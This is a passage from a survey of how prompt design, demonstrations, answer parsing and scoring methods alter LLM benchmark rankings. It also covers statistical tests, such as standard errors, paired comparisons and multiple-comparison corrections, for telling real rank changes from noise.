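Google's table also puts Gemini Pro 1.8 points ahead of GPT-3.5 on MMLU with five demonstrations. Soon after, an outside test in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) found Gemini Pro slightly behind GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Asking for reasoning across seven benchmarks

The Gemini report compares a few models under conditions the developer chose. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*. They took HELM, a widely used evaluation framework with public leaderboards, and changed its prompts with DSPy, a software library that builds prompts and searches for better ones. They tested six models on three general and four medical benchmarks, using five kinds of prompt.

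The baseline was HELM's zero-shot prompt without reasoning. A second prompt put the same instruction into DSPy's template, and a third added a request for step-by-step reasoning. For the other two, methods called BFRS and MIPROv2 also searched for demonstrations. BFRS runs the model on training questions, keeps the responses that score well, tries random sets of up to three of them as demonstrations, and chooses the set that works best on separate validation questions. MIPROv2 also searches over the wording of the instruction.

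Average scores over the seven benchmarks, leaving out MIPROv2, were as follows:

| Model | HELM prompt | DSPy, no reasoning | DSPy, reasoning | Reasoning and BFRS demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 65.1% | 69.4% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 61.7% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 59.7% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 59.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
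| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 49.3% | 59.0% | 60.3% |

The six models rank in the same order by average score in every column and under MIPROv2, although the gaps between them change with the prompt. Asking for reasoning raised the scores of five models by 4.3 to 9.7 points and lowered the score of o3 Mini, the only reasoning model of the six, by 0.5. OpenAI had already trained o3 Mini to reason before answering, so the request added little. A benchmark that forbids written reasoning therefore favours reasoning models, which reason anyway.

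Rankings on individual benchmarks were less stable. Aali and colleagues report that they shifted on five of the seven benchmarks when each model had its best prompt. The leader changed on two, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations). It also changed on those two when every model had the same reasoning prompt, so the changes in leader do not depend on choosing a different prompt for each model.

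On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with HELM's prompt. With the reasoning prompt, Claude gains 14.3 points and o3 Mini gains 0.2, which puts Claude ahead by 35.3% to 34.2%. Claude's lead is 11 questions out of 1,000, well within the 95% confidence intervals, so the results are better evidence that o3 Mini's 13-point lead disappeared than that Claude became the better model. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini goes from 0.8 points ahead to 2.2 points behind when each model has its best prompt, and the confidence intervals overlap in both cases.

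Demonstrations added very little once the models were reasoning. The average over all models was 66.2% with the reasoning prompt and 66.3% with the two methods that also searched for demonstrations. In a separate check on MedCalc-Bench, Aali and colleagues compared prompts with and without reasoning, keeping the instructions and demonstrations the same. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% without reasoning and 21.7% with it.

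Other evidence also suggests that changing the prompt often leaves the top model in place but reorders the models below it. *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on naming the fallacy in a faulty argument, both in one step and after intermediate steps such as analysing the argument. GPT-4 led under both approaches on six of the seven datasets, and Qwen2.5 7B did so on the other. Lower in the ranking, on a dataset of claims about COVID-19, GPT-3.5 dropped from third place to sixth when the models worked in several steps, and Llama 3 8B rose from last to fourth. These rankings use each model's best prompt within each approach.

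Written reasoning can also lower scores. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that chain-of-thought prompts reduced the scores of 13 out of 14 models on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions. But Aali and colleagues' reasoning prompt raised Qwen3 4B's IFEval score from 65.4% to 75.3%, so the effect doesn't depend on the benchmark alone. In the study of inferences like "birds fly", models that scored above 75% zero-shot lost 11.1% on average with chain-of-thought prompts, while one version of GPT-4o gained 17.4%. The standard deviation of the change among those strong models was 15.7%, larger than the average loss, so chain-of-thought prompts can easily reorder models near the top.

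### Demonstrations for reasoning models

DeepSeek reported in 2025 that few-shot prompts lowered the performance of its reasoning model, R1. Many standard benchmarks use few-shot prompts by default. If examples help base models but hurt reasoning models, these benchmarks can rank reasoning models lower than zero-shot tests would.

*Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning about deliberately distorted versions of the real world, supports DeepSeek's observation. A later version of R1 scored a perfect 1.00 zero-shot and between 0.88 and 0.98 with examples, depending on the rules of the distorted world. With examples, it fell behind Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on three of the seven sets of rules. The largest gap was 0.93 for Gemini to 0.88 for R1. Nearly all the models lost accuracy with examples, and some chat models lost far more than R1. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 0.89 to 0.67 on one set.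 The examples may therefore have been a poor fit for the task, in which case the result is only weak evidence about reasoning models in particular.

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about examples. It tested R1 models of several sizes on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. For three sizes, a single worked example with reasoning gave the best accuracy, and more examples rarely helped and often hurt. The large gains it reports are relative to a prompt that asks for an answer directly, so they combine the effect of the example with that of asking for reasoning. Isolating the effect of the example would require a comparison with a zero-shot reasoning prompt. The test is also small, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

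*CODE-DITING* (2025) tested how well models judge whether code does what it should. The plainest prompt worked best for two small models trained on R1's outputs, and more elaborate prompts often made their judgments worse. For ordinary models, the best prompt varied with the model and its size.

In these results, several demonstrations rarely help R1 and its relatives, but the evidence conflicts on whether a single demonstration does. The results cover only one family of models, all from 2025, and current reasoning models may respond differently. On a leaderboard that mixes reasoning models with other models, a five-shot prompt carried over from base-model evaluation may be close to the best setting for some entries and among the worst for others.

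### Demonstrations and passages in the same prompt

In retrieval-augmented generation, demonstrations and retrieved passages share the same context window. If the window holds C tokens, the harness must satisfy

instruction + question + n × d + k × p + room for the answer ≤ C

where n is the number of demonstrations, d their average length and p the average length of a passage. Every token spent on demonstrations is unavailable for evidence.

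Demonstrations can take up much of a small context window. Aali and colleagues' prompts with BFRS demonstrations, never more than three, were on average 1,741 tokens longer than HELM's. The reasoning prompt without demonstrations was only 164 tokens longer, so the demonstrations took up nearly 1,600 tokens, about as much as three BrowseComp-Plus extracts. The Flan models that Hsia and colleagues tested could fit about 20 passages of 100 tokens in their windows, but would have room for only about four alongside such demonstrations. The same demonstrations would fill less than 1% of a 200,000-token window.

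A demonstration of answering from passages may also need its own passages. Three demonstrations with five passages each, plus five for the real question, put 20 passages in the prompt, while the reported k is still 5. The 15 demonstration passages are irrelevant to the real question, and they may reduce the accuracy of reader models that do worse on long prompts, even when the whole prompt fits in the context window.

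If the harness drops passages that do not fit in the context window, as Cao and colleagues' did, adding demonstrations also leaves models with small windows with less evidence. A rank reversal between zero-shot and few-shot prompts could then come from the demonstrations or from the lost evidence.

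## Prompt wording, answer format and scoring method

Demonstrations can raise a model's score just by getting it to answer in a form the evaluation harness can parse. The prompt's wording and requested answer format can have the same effect, so a new prompt may change a ranking even if the models choose the same answers.

### From an answer to a mark

Harnesses score multiple-choice questions in two main ways. In generation scoring, the model writes a response and the harness searches it for an answer, a step called parsing. In likelihood scoring, the harness calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable one as the model's answer, without the model writing a response.

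Berriche and colleagues give an example from SECURE, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks they audited. The question is in which incident attackers used a "rogue master", a device posing as a system's controller, to control emergency systems. The options are (A) the Maroochy water breach, (B) the 2017 Dallas siren incident, (C) the Stuxnet attack and (D) the BlackEnergy attack. The correct answer is B.

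Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, used a simple parsing rule that would suit this item. The harness stops the model after eight tokens, capitalises the response and looks for one of the letters A to D standing alone. If there is none, the answer counts as wrong. Here is the rule applied to five invented responses, all from a model that knows the answer:

| Response | What the rule finds | Mark |
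|---|---|---|
| B | B | Correct |
| The answer is B. | B | Correct |
| 2017 Dallas siren incident | Nothing | Wrong |
| It was a 2017 attack on Dallas | A, from the word "a" | Wrong |
| The rogue master attack happened in Dallas, [cut off before "so B"] | Nothing | Wrong |

The prompt influences which of these responses a model gives. If the prompt ends with an instruction to reply with the letter only, the model may write "B". If the prompt ends with "Your choice:", the same model may name the incident and get no credit. An evaluator would see a large effect of prompt wording, although the model chose the same option both times.

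Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, began its response to the SECURE item by copying out the list of options. The parser took the first letter in the response, A, as the answer. Primus-Merged gave an explanation or a copied list on 950 of the 1,072 questions in that task, and scored 11.4%. It scored 78.5% when Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompt and had a language model read the answers.

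Parsing fails much more often for some models than for others. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern matching failed on 21.8% of the MMLU responses from a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, but on only 0.3% of those from the similar-sized Gemma 3 4B. Larger models don't always fail less often, since the rate for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 was 9.0%. *ABCD* (2026) reports that its first parsing rule worked on over 95% of responses from most models but only 70 to 80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting faults such as missing spaces. Later rules parsed some of the remaining responses, and the harness picked an option at random when every rule failed.

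Many evaluators now have a language model read the responses. The harness in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) first tries to match a series of patterns, then asks GPT-4o mini for the answer letter, and uses the pattern result only if GPT-4o mini fails. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on an open European model, also uses a language model as judge, having compared both methods with 1,200 human marks.

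Likelihood scoring avoids parsing but has problems of its own. Parupudi's version gives the model the question without the options, then scores each option o, made up of n tokens, as a continuation:

score(o) = (1/n) × [log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + ...]

Dividing by n keeps long options from losing just because they are long. Suppose the Dallas option has six tokens whose log-probabilities add up to −18, and "Stuxnet attack" has four that add up to −10. Their scores are −3.0 and −2.5, so the harness records Stuxnet as the answer. Stuxnet is much more famous, and its name is likely to follow almost any question about industrial hacking. A model could make this mistake and still choose Dallas when the prompt lists all four options together.

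Alzahrani and colleagues distinguish three versions of likelihood scoring:

| Version | What the model sees | What the harness compares |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | Question and all options | The probabilities of the letters A to D |
| Hybrid | Question and all options | The probability of each option's text, adjusted for length |
| Cloze | Question and one option at a time | The probability of each option's text, adjusted for length |

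Symbol scoring gave the highest accuracy but also the strongest bias towards particular letters or positions. Cloze scoring nearly removed the bias but gave low scores. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend the hybrid as a compromise. The choice affects some models far more than others. Yi-6B fell from third place to seventh or eighth of eleven when the researchers switched from symbol to cloze scoring or replaced the letters with rare symbols, while Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B never moved more than two places under any change they tried.

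### The fragility grid

Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that formatting changes that kept a prompt's meaning could change the ranking of models. Mizrahi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a score from a single prompt wording is one point from a wide distribution of scores.

Parupudi's study, from August 2026, extends this work to scoring methods and individual questions. Parupudi tested twelve open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on the same 3,679 four-option questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, under 26 zero-shot settings. Of these, 24 use four prompts that require a written answer, each with the options in six orders. The other two use cloze-style likelihood scoring. Parupudi calls this design a fragility grid. Its reference setting labels the options A to D, keeps their original order and requires a written answer.

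Gemma 4 31B, which led the reference ranking, scored between 31% and 89% depending on the setting. Even the steadiest models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.1 8B, varied by almost 19 points. Kendall's tau between the reference ranking and the other 25 rankings averaged 0.42, so a typical change of setting reversed the order of about 19 of the 66 pairs of models. The lowest tau was −0.09.

Parupudi also defines a champion set, which contains every model that ranks first under at least one setting in the grid. It has four members here:

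| End of prompt | Option labels | Winner over six option orders | Winning score | Lead in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer with the letter only:" | A. | Gemma 4 31B, all six | 87.3–88.6% | 158–206 |
| "The correct option is" | (A) | Gemma 4 31B, all six | 81.5–82.5% | 187–240 |
| "Your choice:" | A) | Gemma 4 31B four times, Qwen3 14B twice | 74.2–75.4% | 7–27 |
| "Answer (1-4):" | 1. | Qwen3 14B, all six | 60.1–62.8% | 91–292 |
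| "Answer:" (two likelihood prompts, no options shown) | None | Llama 3.3 70B once, Mixtral 8x7B once | 61.0%, 60.5% | 1, 3 |

The size of a champion set depends on how many settings the evaluator tries and does not reflect the winning margins. Llama 3.3 70B leads by one item and Mixtral by three, so which of them came first is a matter of chance. It is more notable that Mixtral competes for first place under likelihood scoring, since it ranks eleventh in the reference setting.

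The ranking change from switching letter labels to digits is much better supported. Qwen3 14B, which ranks sixth in the reference setting, replaces Gemma 4 31B in first place under every option order. The two prompts differ in more than their labels, although Parupudi presents that as the only difference. The letter prompt ends "Answer with the letter only:" and the digit prompt ends "Answer (1-4):", so only the letter prompt rules out a longer reply. With the options in their original order, Qwen3 14B's score falls from 79.9% with letters to 62.7% with digits, but it comes first because the models that ranked above it lose even more.

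The harness limits responses to eight tokens and its parser accepts only a lone digit, so much of that loss could come from responses it could not parse. The winning scores are highest with the one prompt that tells the model to write only a letter, which fits this explanation. Parupudi recorded how often parsing failed but has not yet separated unreadable answers from wrong ones.

Parupudi compared the three kinds of change by counting the items that a model answers correctly under every version of one choice, with the others held at the reference. The average model gets about 75% of items right in the reference setting, 60% under all six option orders, 40% under all four written-answer prompts, and 31% under the reference and both likelihood prompts. Scoring method therefore reduced the count more than option order did, even though a model had only three chances to miss each item, compared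 with six for option order. Scoring method caused the largest drop for nine of the twelve models.

However, "scoring method" covers two changes here, because the likelihood prompts both score answers by probability and hide the options, which makes a multiple-choice question closer to a test of recall. Adding symbol or hybrid scoring to the grid would show how much of the damage comes from each change.

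The two likelihood settings strongly affect several of the main results. Without them, the champion set shrinks to Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 14B. They probably also produced Gemma 4 31B's 31%, because the model ranks ninth and tenth under them and only the other three Gemma models have lower minimum scores. But the likelihood settings cannot explain the low average tau. Even if both had the lowest value in the grid, −0.09, the other 23 comparisons would still average only about 0.46. Most of the reordering therefore happened among settings in which the models wrote their answers.

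Parupudi also compares models on individual items. An item is stable for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 settings or wrong under all 26. Neighbouring models in the reference ranking are tied on the items that are stable for both, and Parupudi concludes that these items do not support the order of any neighbouring pair. The test is too strict to show that, because an item can separate two models only if one gets it right under all 26 settings and the other gets it wrong under all 26. Llama 3.2 3B and Mixtral count as tied under this test, even though Llama 3.2 3B does not outscore Mixtral under any setting and trails it by 8.2 points in the reference setting. Counting how many settings reverse a pair is more informative. Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 14B, which are 0.1 points apart in the reference ranking, reverse under 21 of the 26 settings.

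These results concern four-option multiple-choice questions, and Parupudi does not claim that effects of the same size would appear in the strongest commercial models. TruthfulQA, one of the four benchmarks, is also flawed because its correct option always comes first in the reference setting. Excluding it reduces the champion set to three but hardly changes the average tau, which is then 0.41.

### Eight cybersecurity benchmarks under one harness

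Parupudi varied settings on purpose. In September 2026, Berriche and colleagues examined the settings that published benchmarks already use. They ran ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 48,662 questions from eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They write the score of model m on a benchmark as five nested steps:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The innermost step is the dataset D, with its questions and answer key. P turns each question into a prompt, I runs the model on it, E extracts an answer and marks it, and A combines the marks into a score. Because each step works on the output of the one before, a late step cannot recover an answer that an early step lost. The audit found faults at every stage, and these are some of the largest at the first four:

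| Step | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Wrong answer keys | 238 errors among 998 keys checked because most models disagreed with them |
| Prompt | CyberMetric shows the answer format with an "X" in place of the letter, and Gemma 4 often copied the X | 4.0%, against a median of 91.9% for unaffected models |
| Inference | RedSage-Bench stops the model at the first line break | Qwen3.6 scores 0.0% instead of 85.9% |
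| Inference | SecEval allows five tokens, but the service running GPT-5.4 rejects limits below 16 | 0.3% instead of 81.4% |
| Extraction | RedSage-Bench has one rule that requires an exact match and another that checks only how the response begins | Primus-Merged scores 0.3% or 80.0% on the same responses |
| Extraction | CTI-Bench leaves unreadable answers out of the total on one task | Gemma 4 scores 100% from two readable answers out of 1,000 |

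The 85.9-point loss came from a stop sequence, which is text that makes the harness end the response. The stop sequence was a line break, and Qwen3.6 produced one while writing out its reasoning, before it had answered, so the harness received an empty answer to every question. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because the service returned only error messages, and the parser found a few letters in them that happened to match the answer key.

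Berriche and colleagues also compared likelihood and generation scoring on RedSage-Bench. They removed the faulty stop sequence first, so this comparison is separate from the 85.9-point loss. The standardised score in the last column is the unweighted average of the benchmark's five task scores.

| Model | Likelihood | Generation, parsed by pattern | Standardised harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.6% | 45.7% | 86.9% |
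| Qwen3.6 35B | 59.2% | 85.9% | 87.3% |

Gemma leads the other model by 27 points under one method and trails it by 40 under another, but the two are 0.4 points apart under the standardised harness. Each of the first two methods suited one model and badly underestimated the other, so neither gap is much evidence of which model knows more about cybersecurity.

The standardised harness uses the same policy on every benchmark wherever the task permits. Models generate the most probable token at each step, with enough room to finish their answers and no stop sequence. GPT-5.4 then marks each response, and unreadable answers count as wrong. Because GPT-5.4 is also one of the ranked models, Berriche and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 re-mark the other nine models' responses on almost all the tasks. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of the verdicts. GPT-5.4 was less reliable on 120 responses chosen because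 they were hard to read, marking 113 of them correctly.

Nine of the ten models moved at least three ranks on at least one benchmark when the standardised harness replaced the original ones. The exception, GPT-5.4, would have moved from last place to first on SecEval if the comparison had used the 0.3% it scores with the released settings instead of the repaired 81.4%. Gemma 4 rose three to seven places on each of the eight benchmarks. Spearman's rho between the old and new rankings ranged from 0.73 on CyberMetric to −0.47 on MMLU-CS, which has only 100 questions.

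The top of the ranking changed less. On five of the eight benchmarks, neither GPT-5.4 nor Sonnet 4.6 changed rank. Most of the changes were among open models, including four that developers had specialised for cybersecurity. All four fell three to seven places on MMLU-CS, so a buyer who trusted the original ranking could have mistaken an advantage from the harness for a benefit of specialist training.

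### The case that prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompts each. The prompts differed in their instructions, option labels and requested answer format. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each response matched the correct answer. For every pair of prompts, Hua and colleagues calculated Spearman's rho between the two model rankings. The averages below compare rigid scoring with the judge on the same models, seven for MATH and four for each of the other benchmarks.

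| Benchmark | Rigid method | Rho, rigid | Rho, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Likelihood | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | Likelihood | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Likelihood | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Extraction and algebraic comparison | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, was scored only with the judge, and rho was 0.81. Scores, like rankings, were steadier with the judge. Under likelihood scoring, Gemma 2 9B's score on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 90% across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

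The judge can also change how far apart two models appear. In another test of two older models, Mistral 7B led Llama 2 7B by an average of 24 points under rigid scoring and 7 with the judge, because rigid scoring had missed many more of Llama's correct answers than of Mistral's.

These results support the argument unevenly. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the rigid method was likelihood scoring, which collected no written responses, so the two methods did not score the same answers. The improvement there shows that generation with a judge is steadier than this likelihood scoring, but not that parsers had been misreading answers. Only NarrativeQA and MATH compare two ways of marking free text. The judge helped considerably on NarrativeQA, where word overlap gives "Fifty years" only half credit if the reference answer is "50 years". On MATH it made no difference, because the rule-based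 method already recognised equivalent expressions. A carefully written rule can therefore be as steady as a judge when answers have a predictable form.

With four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers rho from 1 to 0.8, so the 0.50 on GPQA Diamond still reflects substantial reordering, even with the judge. When Hua and colleagues included all seven models, rho there rose to 0.90, at least partly because the three commercial models add pairs that are easy to order.

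Human marking gave a similar result. Annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve prompts. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that prompts have minimal impact. But the model was right under some prompts and wrong under others on the remaining 27%, and on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions. These differences can cancel out in a model's total score.

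### What better answer reading would change

Some effects in the 2026 studies would disappear with a better method of extracting answers from responses. One is Primus-Merged's 80-point difference between two matching rules on the same responses. Qwen3 14B's win in the digit settings is probably another. Four of the twelve multiple-choice prompts that Hua and colleagues used label the options with numbers, yet when the judge scored the responses, no model's ARC-Challenge scores had a standard deviation above about 2 points. Those scores would have varied more if digits themselves made it much harder for models to answer. This evidence is indirect because the studies tested different models, but it is hard to reconcile with a loss of 17 points or more from relabelling the options.

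In other cases the response does not contain the answer. A judge cannot recover what Qwen3.6 would have written after the line break, or the letter that a model in Parupudi's grid would have given as its ninth token, so the evaluator has to fix the prompt or the limits and run the model again. These are still failures of measurement, as Hua and colleagues argue.

Berriche and colleagues estimated how much each kind of repair contributed to the new rankings. To isolate the effect of the new prompts and limits, they scored the original and new responses with the same pattern-matching rule. To isolate the effect of reading the responses more accurately, they scored the new responses with both the rule and the judge. A lower rank correlation (rho) means more reordering.

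| Benchmark | New responses, same rule | Same responses, judge instead of rule |
|---|---|---|
| AthenaBench | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| CyberMetric | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| MMLU-CS | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| SECURE | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| SecBench | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| SecEval | −0.19 | 0.27 |

On five of the eight benchmarks, generating new responses changed the ranking more than reading the original responses more accurately did. On AthenaBench, the judge hardly changed the ranking. An evaluator who kept the original responses and only replaced the parser would therefore have missed much of the reordering. The new responses combine many changes, so these figures do not separate the effect of restoring missing answers from the effect of models choosing different ones.

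Option order should still affect scores however accurately a model's answers are extracted. *Flaw or Artifact?* does not test this, because its twelve prompts always list the options in the same order. In Parupudi's grid, which used a prompt that asked only for a letter, the average model lost about a fifth of its correct answers under at least one arrangement when only the order changed. Weaker models lost more. Llama 3.2 3B answered 55% of questions correctly in the reference setting but only 29% correctly under all six orders, while Gemma 4 31B fell from 88% to 80%. Some of these losses may be parsing failures, but Alzahrani and colleagues also found order effects with symbol scoring, which involves no parsing. When they shuffled the options on three MMLU subjects, 12 of 55 pairs of models swapped places in the ranking (tau = 0.56).

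These changes affect rankings less than they affect individual answers. With the letter-only prompt, Gemma 4 31B came first by more than 150 items under every option order. Second place went to Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B or Gemma 4 26B, depending on the option order; these three are within a point of one another in the reference setting. Small wording changes can matter even less. In experiments by Alzahrani and colleagues, tau stayed above 0.9 when the subject's name was removed from the MMLU prompt or when the prompt ended with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:".

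The difference between likelihood and generation scoring would also remain, since likelihood scoring produces no text for a judge to read. Evaluators can avoid it by using one method for every model, but for many commercial models generation scoring is the only option. Berriche and colleagues could not use likelihood scoring with GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6 because the services they used do not provide the necessary probabilities. A ranking that includes such models therefore has to use written answers for every model.

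Hua and colleagues are therefore probably right about the largest prompt effects, including most of the swings of 40 points or more. Their evidence is weaker for close comparisons between models, where the order of the options or the wording of a hard question can still determine which model ranks first. Rerunning Parupudi's 24 written-answer settings with room for full responses and a judge to read them would show how low the average tau remains.

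## Telling a real rank change from sampling noise

Two models can swap ranks between settings even when neither setting favours one over the other. A new prompt or retriever turns some of a model's right answers wrong and some of its wrong answers right. Over a huge set of questions these changes might cancel out, but over a few hundred they usually leave a small difference in score. A model's answers can also change when the evaluator repeats the same run. In Parupudi's grid, Llama 3.3 70B came first by one item out of 3,679, which is well within the variation expected from these effects.

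### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model can correctly answer a share p of all the questions that a benchmark might have included. Its accuracy on a random sample of n questions varies from sample to sample, and the standard deviation of that accuracy is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of samples give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy, p. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error is 5 points with 100 questions and 1.7 points with 830. If two models answer separate samples, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

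The reversal of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 on BrowseComp-Plus makes a good test case. Standard errors, in points, are in brackets.

| | BM25 | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.04% (1.36) | 28.67% (1.57) |
| Sonnet 4 | 14.34% (1.22) | 36.75% (1.67) |
| Gap | Gemini by 4.70 (1.83) | Sonnet by 8.08 (2.29) |
| Gap in standard errors | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The swing from one gap to the other is 12.8 points. Its standard error is √(1.83² + 2.29²), or 2.93, so the swing is about 4.4 standard errors. If the retriever affected both models equally, a swing that large would occur less than once in 50,000 comparisons.

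This is strong evidence of an interaction, but the evidence for a rank reversal is only as strong as the evidence for the weaker of the two leads, Gemini's, which is 2.6 standard errors.

### Comparing models question by question

The calculation above treats the four scores as if they came from four separate sets of questions. In fact both models answered the same 830. A hard question tends to defeat both, so some of the luck in choosing questions affects both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A paired test takes account of this. Let b be the number of questions that only model A answers correctly, and c the number that only model B does. Then

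gap = (b − c)/n

SE of the gap = √[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / √n

With BM25, Gemini answered 158 questions correctly and Sonnet 119. If their successes were unrelated, both would have answered about 23 of the same questions correctly, and the formula would give the same standard error as before, 1.83 points. If they had 70 correct answers in common, Gemini alone would be right on 88 questions (b) and Sonnet alone on 49 (c). The standard error would fall to 1.40 points, and Gemini's lead would be 3.4 standard errors instead of 2.6. The overlap cannot be calculated from the total scores, so a paired test needs both models' results for each question.

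The swing can also be tested with paired data. Each question gets a value from −2 to 2, always a whole number, equal to Sonnet's mark minus Gemini's with the dense retriever, minus the same difference with BM25. The swing is the average of these values over the 830 questions, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √830.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated paired standard errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores was close to that of a single model's score. Without pairing, it would be about 1.4 times as large, so pairing helps as much as doubling the number of questions. If the same pattern holds for BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini's lead with BM25 is about 3.6 standard errors and the swing is about 6.

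Pairing answers to the same question can determine whether an effect is distinguishable from zero. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into several steps. One scaffold, ReAct, lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.7 to +0.2 when Gringras treated the two sets of answers as independent, and from −1.2 to −0.2 when the analysis paired them by question. Only the paired interval excludes zero. The effect is still smaller than the 2 points that Gringras had chosen as the smallest difference likely to matter.

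### Picking one pair out of 45

Gemini and Sonnet stand out among the 45 pairs because they have the largest swing of any pair that reversed. A threshold of 1.96 standard errors gives a false alarm 5% of the time for a pair chosen in advance, but among ten equally good models, at least one pair will exceed it about 60% of the time.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of pairs. With 45 pairs, the threshold rises to about 3.3 standard errors. The swing of 4.4 standard errors is well above this threshold, and Sonnet's lead with the dense retriever is just above it. Gemini's lead with BM25 is below it, unless pairing strengthens that result as much as Wang's rule suggests. The retriever almost certainly affects these two models differently, but it is less certain that Gemini is the better agent with BM25.

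Picking out the pair with the largest swing also exaggerates the size of the effect. Chance probably enlarged that swing, so a new set of 830 questions would probably show a swing of less than 12.8 points.

A leaderboard can account for multiple comparisons by giving each model a range of ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compute these ranges by running a paired test on every pair of models and applying Holm's correction (a less strict relative of Bonferroni's). If 2 of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and 9 are significantly worse, its range is third to sixth. An evaluator can also require a minimum gap, such as 2 points, because trivial differences can be statistically significant on a very large benchmark.

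### Near ties

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also change order in the table from Chen and colleagues. Opus leads by 1.2 points with BM25, and Sonnet leads by 0.6 with the dense retriever. If the samples are independent, those gaps are 0.7 and 0.3 standard errors. Neither is large enough to establish which model is better, so the switch is not evidence of a real rank change.

Adding questions helps only slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The benchmark would need about 6,800 questions for a 1.2-point gap at these accuracies to reach 1.96 standard errors, or perhaps half that with a paired comparison.

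Near ties explain many of the large jumps in published rankings. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models under several prompts. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 across prompts, 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. But scores in the middle of the ranking were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model several places.

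The standard error also assumes that the questions are a random sample, which benchmark questions seldom are. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looks for questions that favour one family of models over another of equal ability, then builds smaller tests with few such questions and compares them with matched random tests. Overall rankings were stable, but on four of five benchmarks, nearly tied models swapped places more often in these tests than in the random ones. The choice of questions can therefore affect the order of close models more than the standard error implies.

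### How many questions are enough

Earlier studies of retrieval-augmented generation disagreed about how much the order and number of passages affect answers. *Lost in the Evidence?* (May 2026), a reproducibility study, finds that the choice of questions is a major source of variation and that small question sets can hide or exaggerate the effect of passage order.

In a hypothetical example, moving the best passage to the end of the prompt raises a model's accuracy by 5 points, and 20% of its answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

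| Questions | Standard error of the measured effect | Where 95% of measured effects fall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 points | −3.7 to 13.7 |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| 1,500 | 1.1 points | 2.8 to 7.2 |

With 100 questions, one team could find no effect and another an effect of 12 points, though both ran the experiment properly.

*Lost in the Evidence?* chooses the number of questions by experiment. It repeatedly draws subsets of several sizes, finds a size at which the trends are stable and the cost is reasonable, and then keeps the chosen questions fixed for the remaining tests. This method uses the real models and data, so there is no need to guess how many answers will change. But stability can be misleading if the subsets are a large part of the available pool. Two subsets of 900 questions from a pool of 1,000 must share at least 800, so their results will agree closely even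 if a new pool would give a different result.

The study re-examined an earlier industry experiment and traced discrepancies partly to limited question coverage and partly to the use of language models as judges. It also found that the effects of passage order and context size depend strongly on the model and on retrieval quality. Testing with more questions would measure the dependence on the model more precisely but would not remove it.

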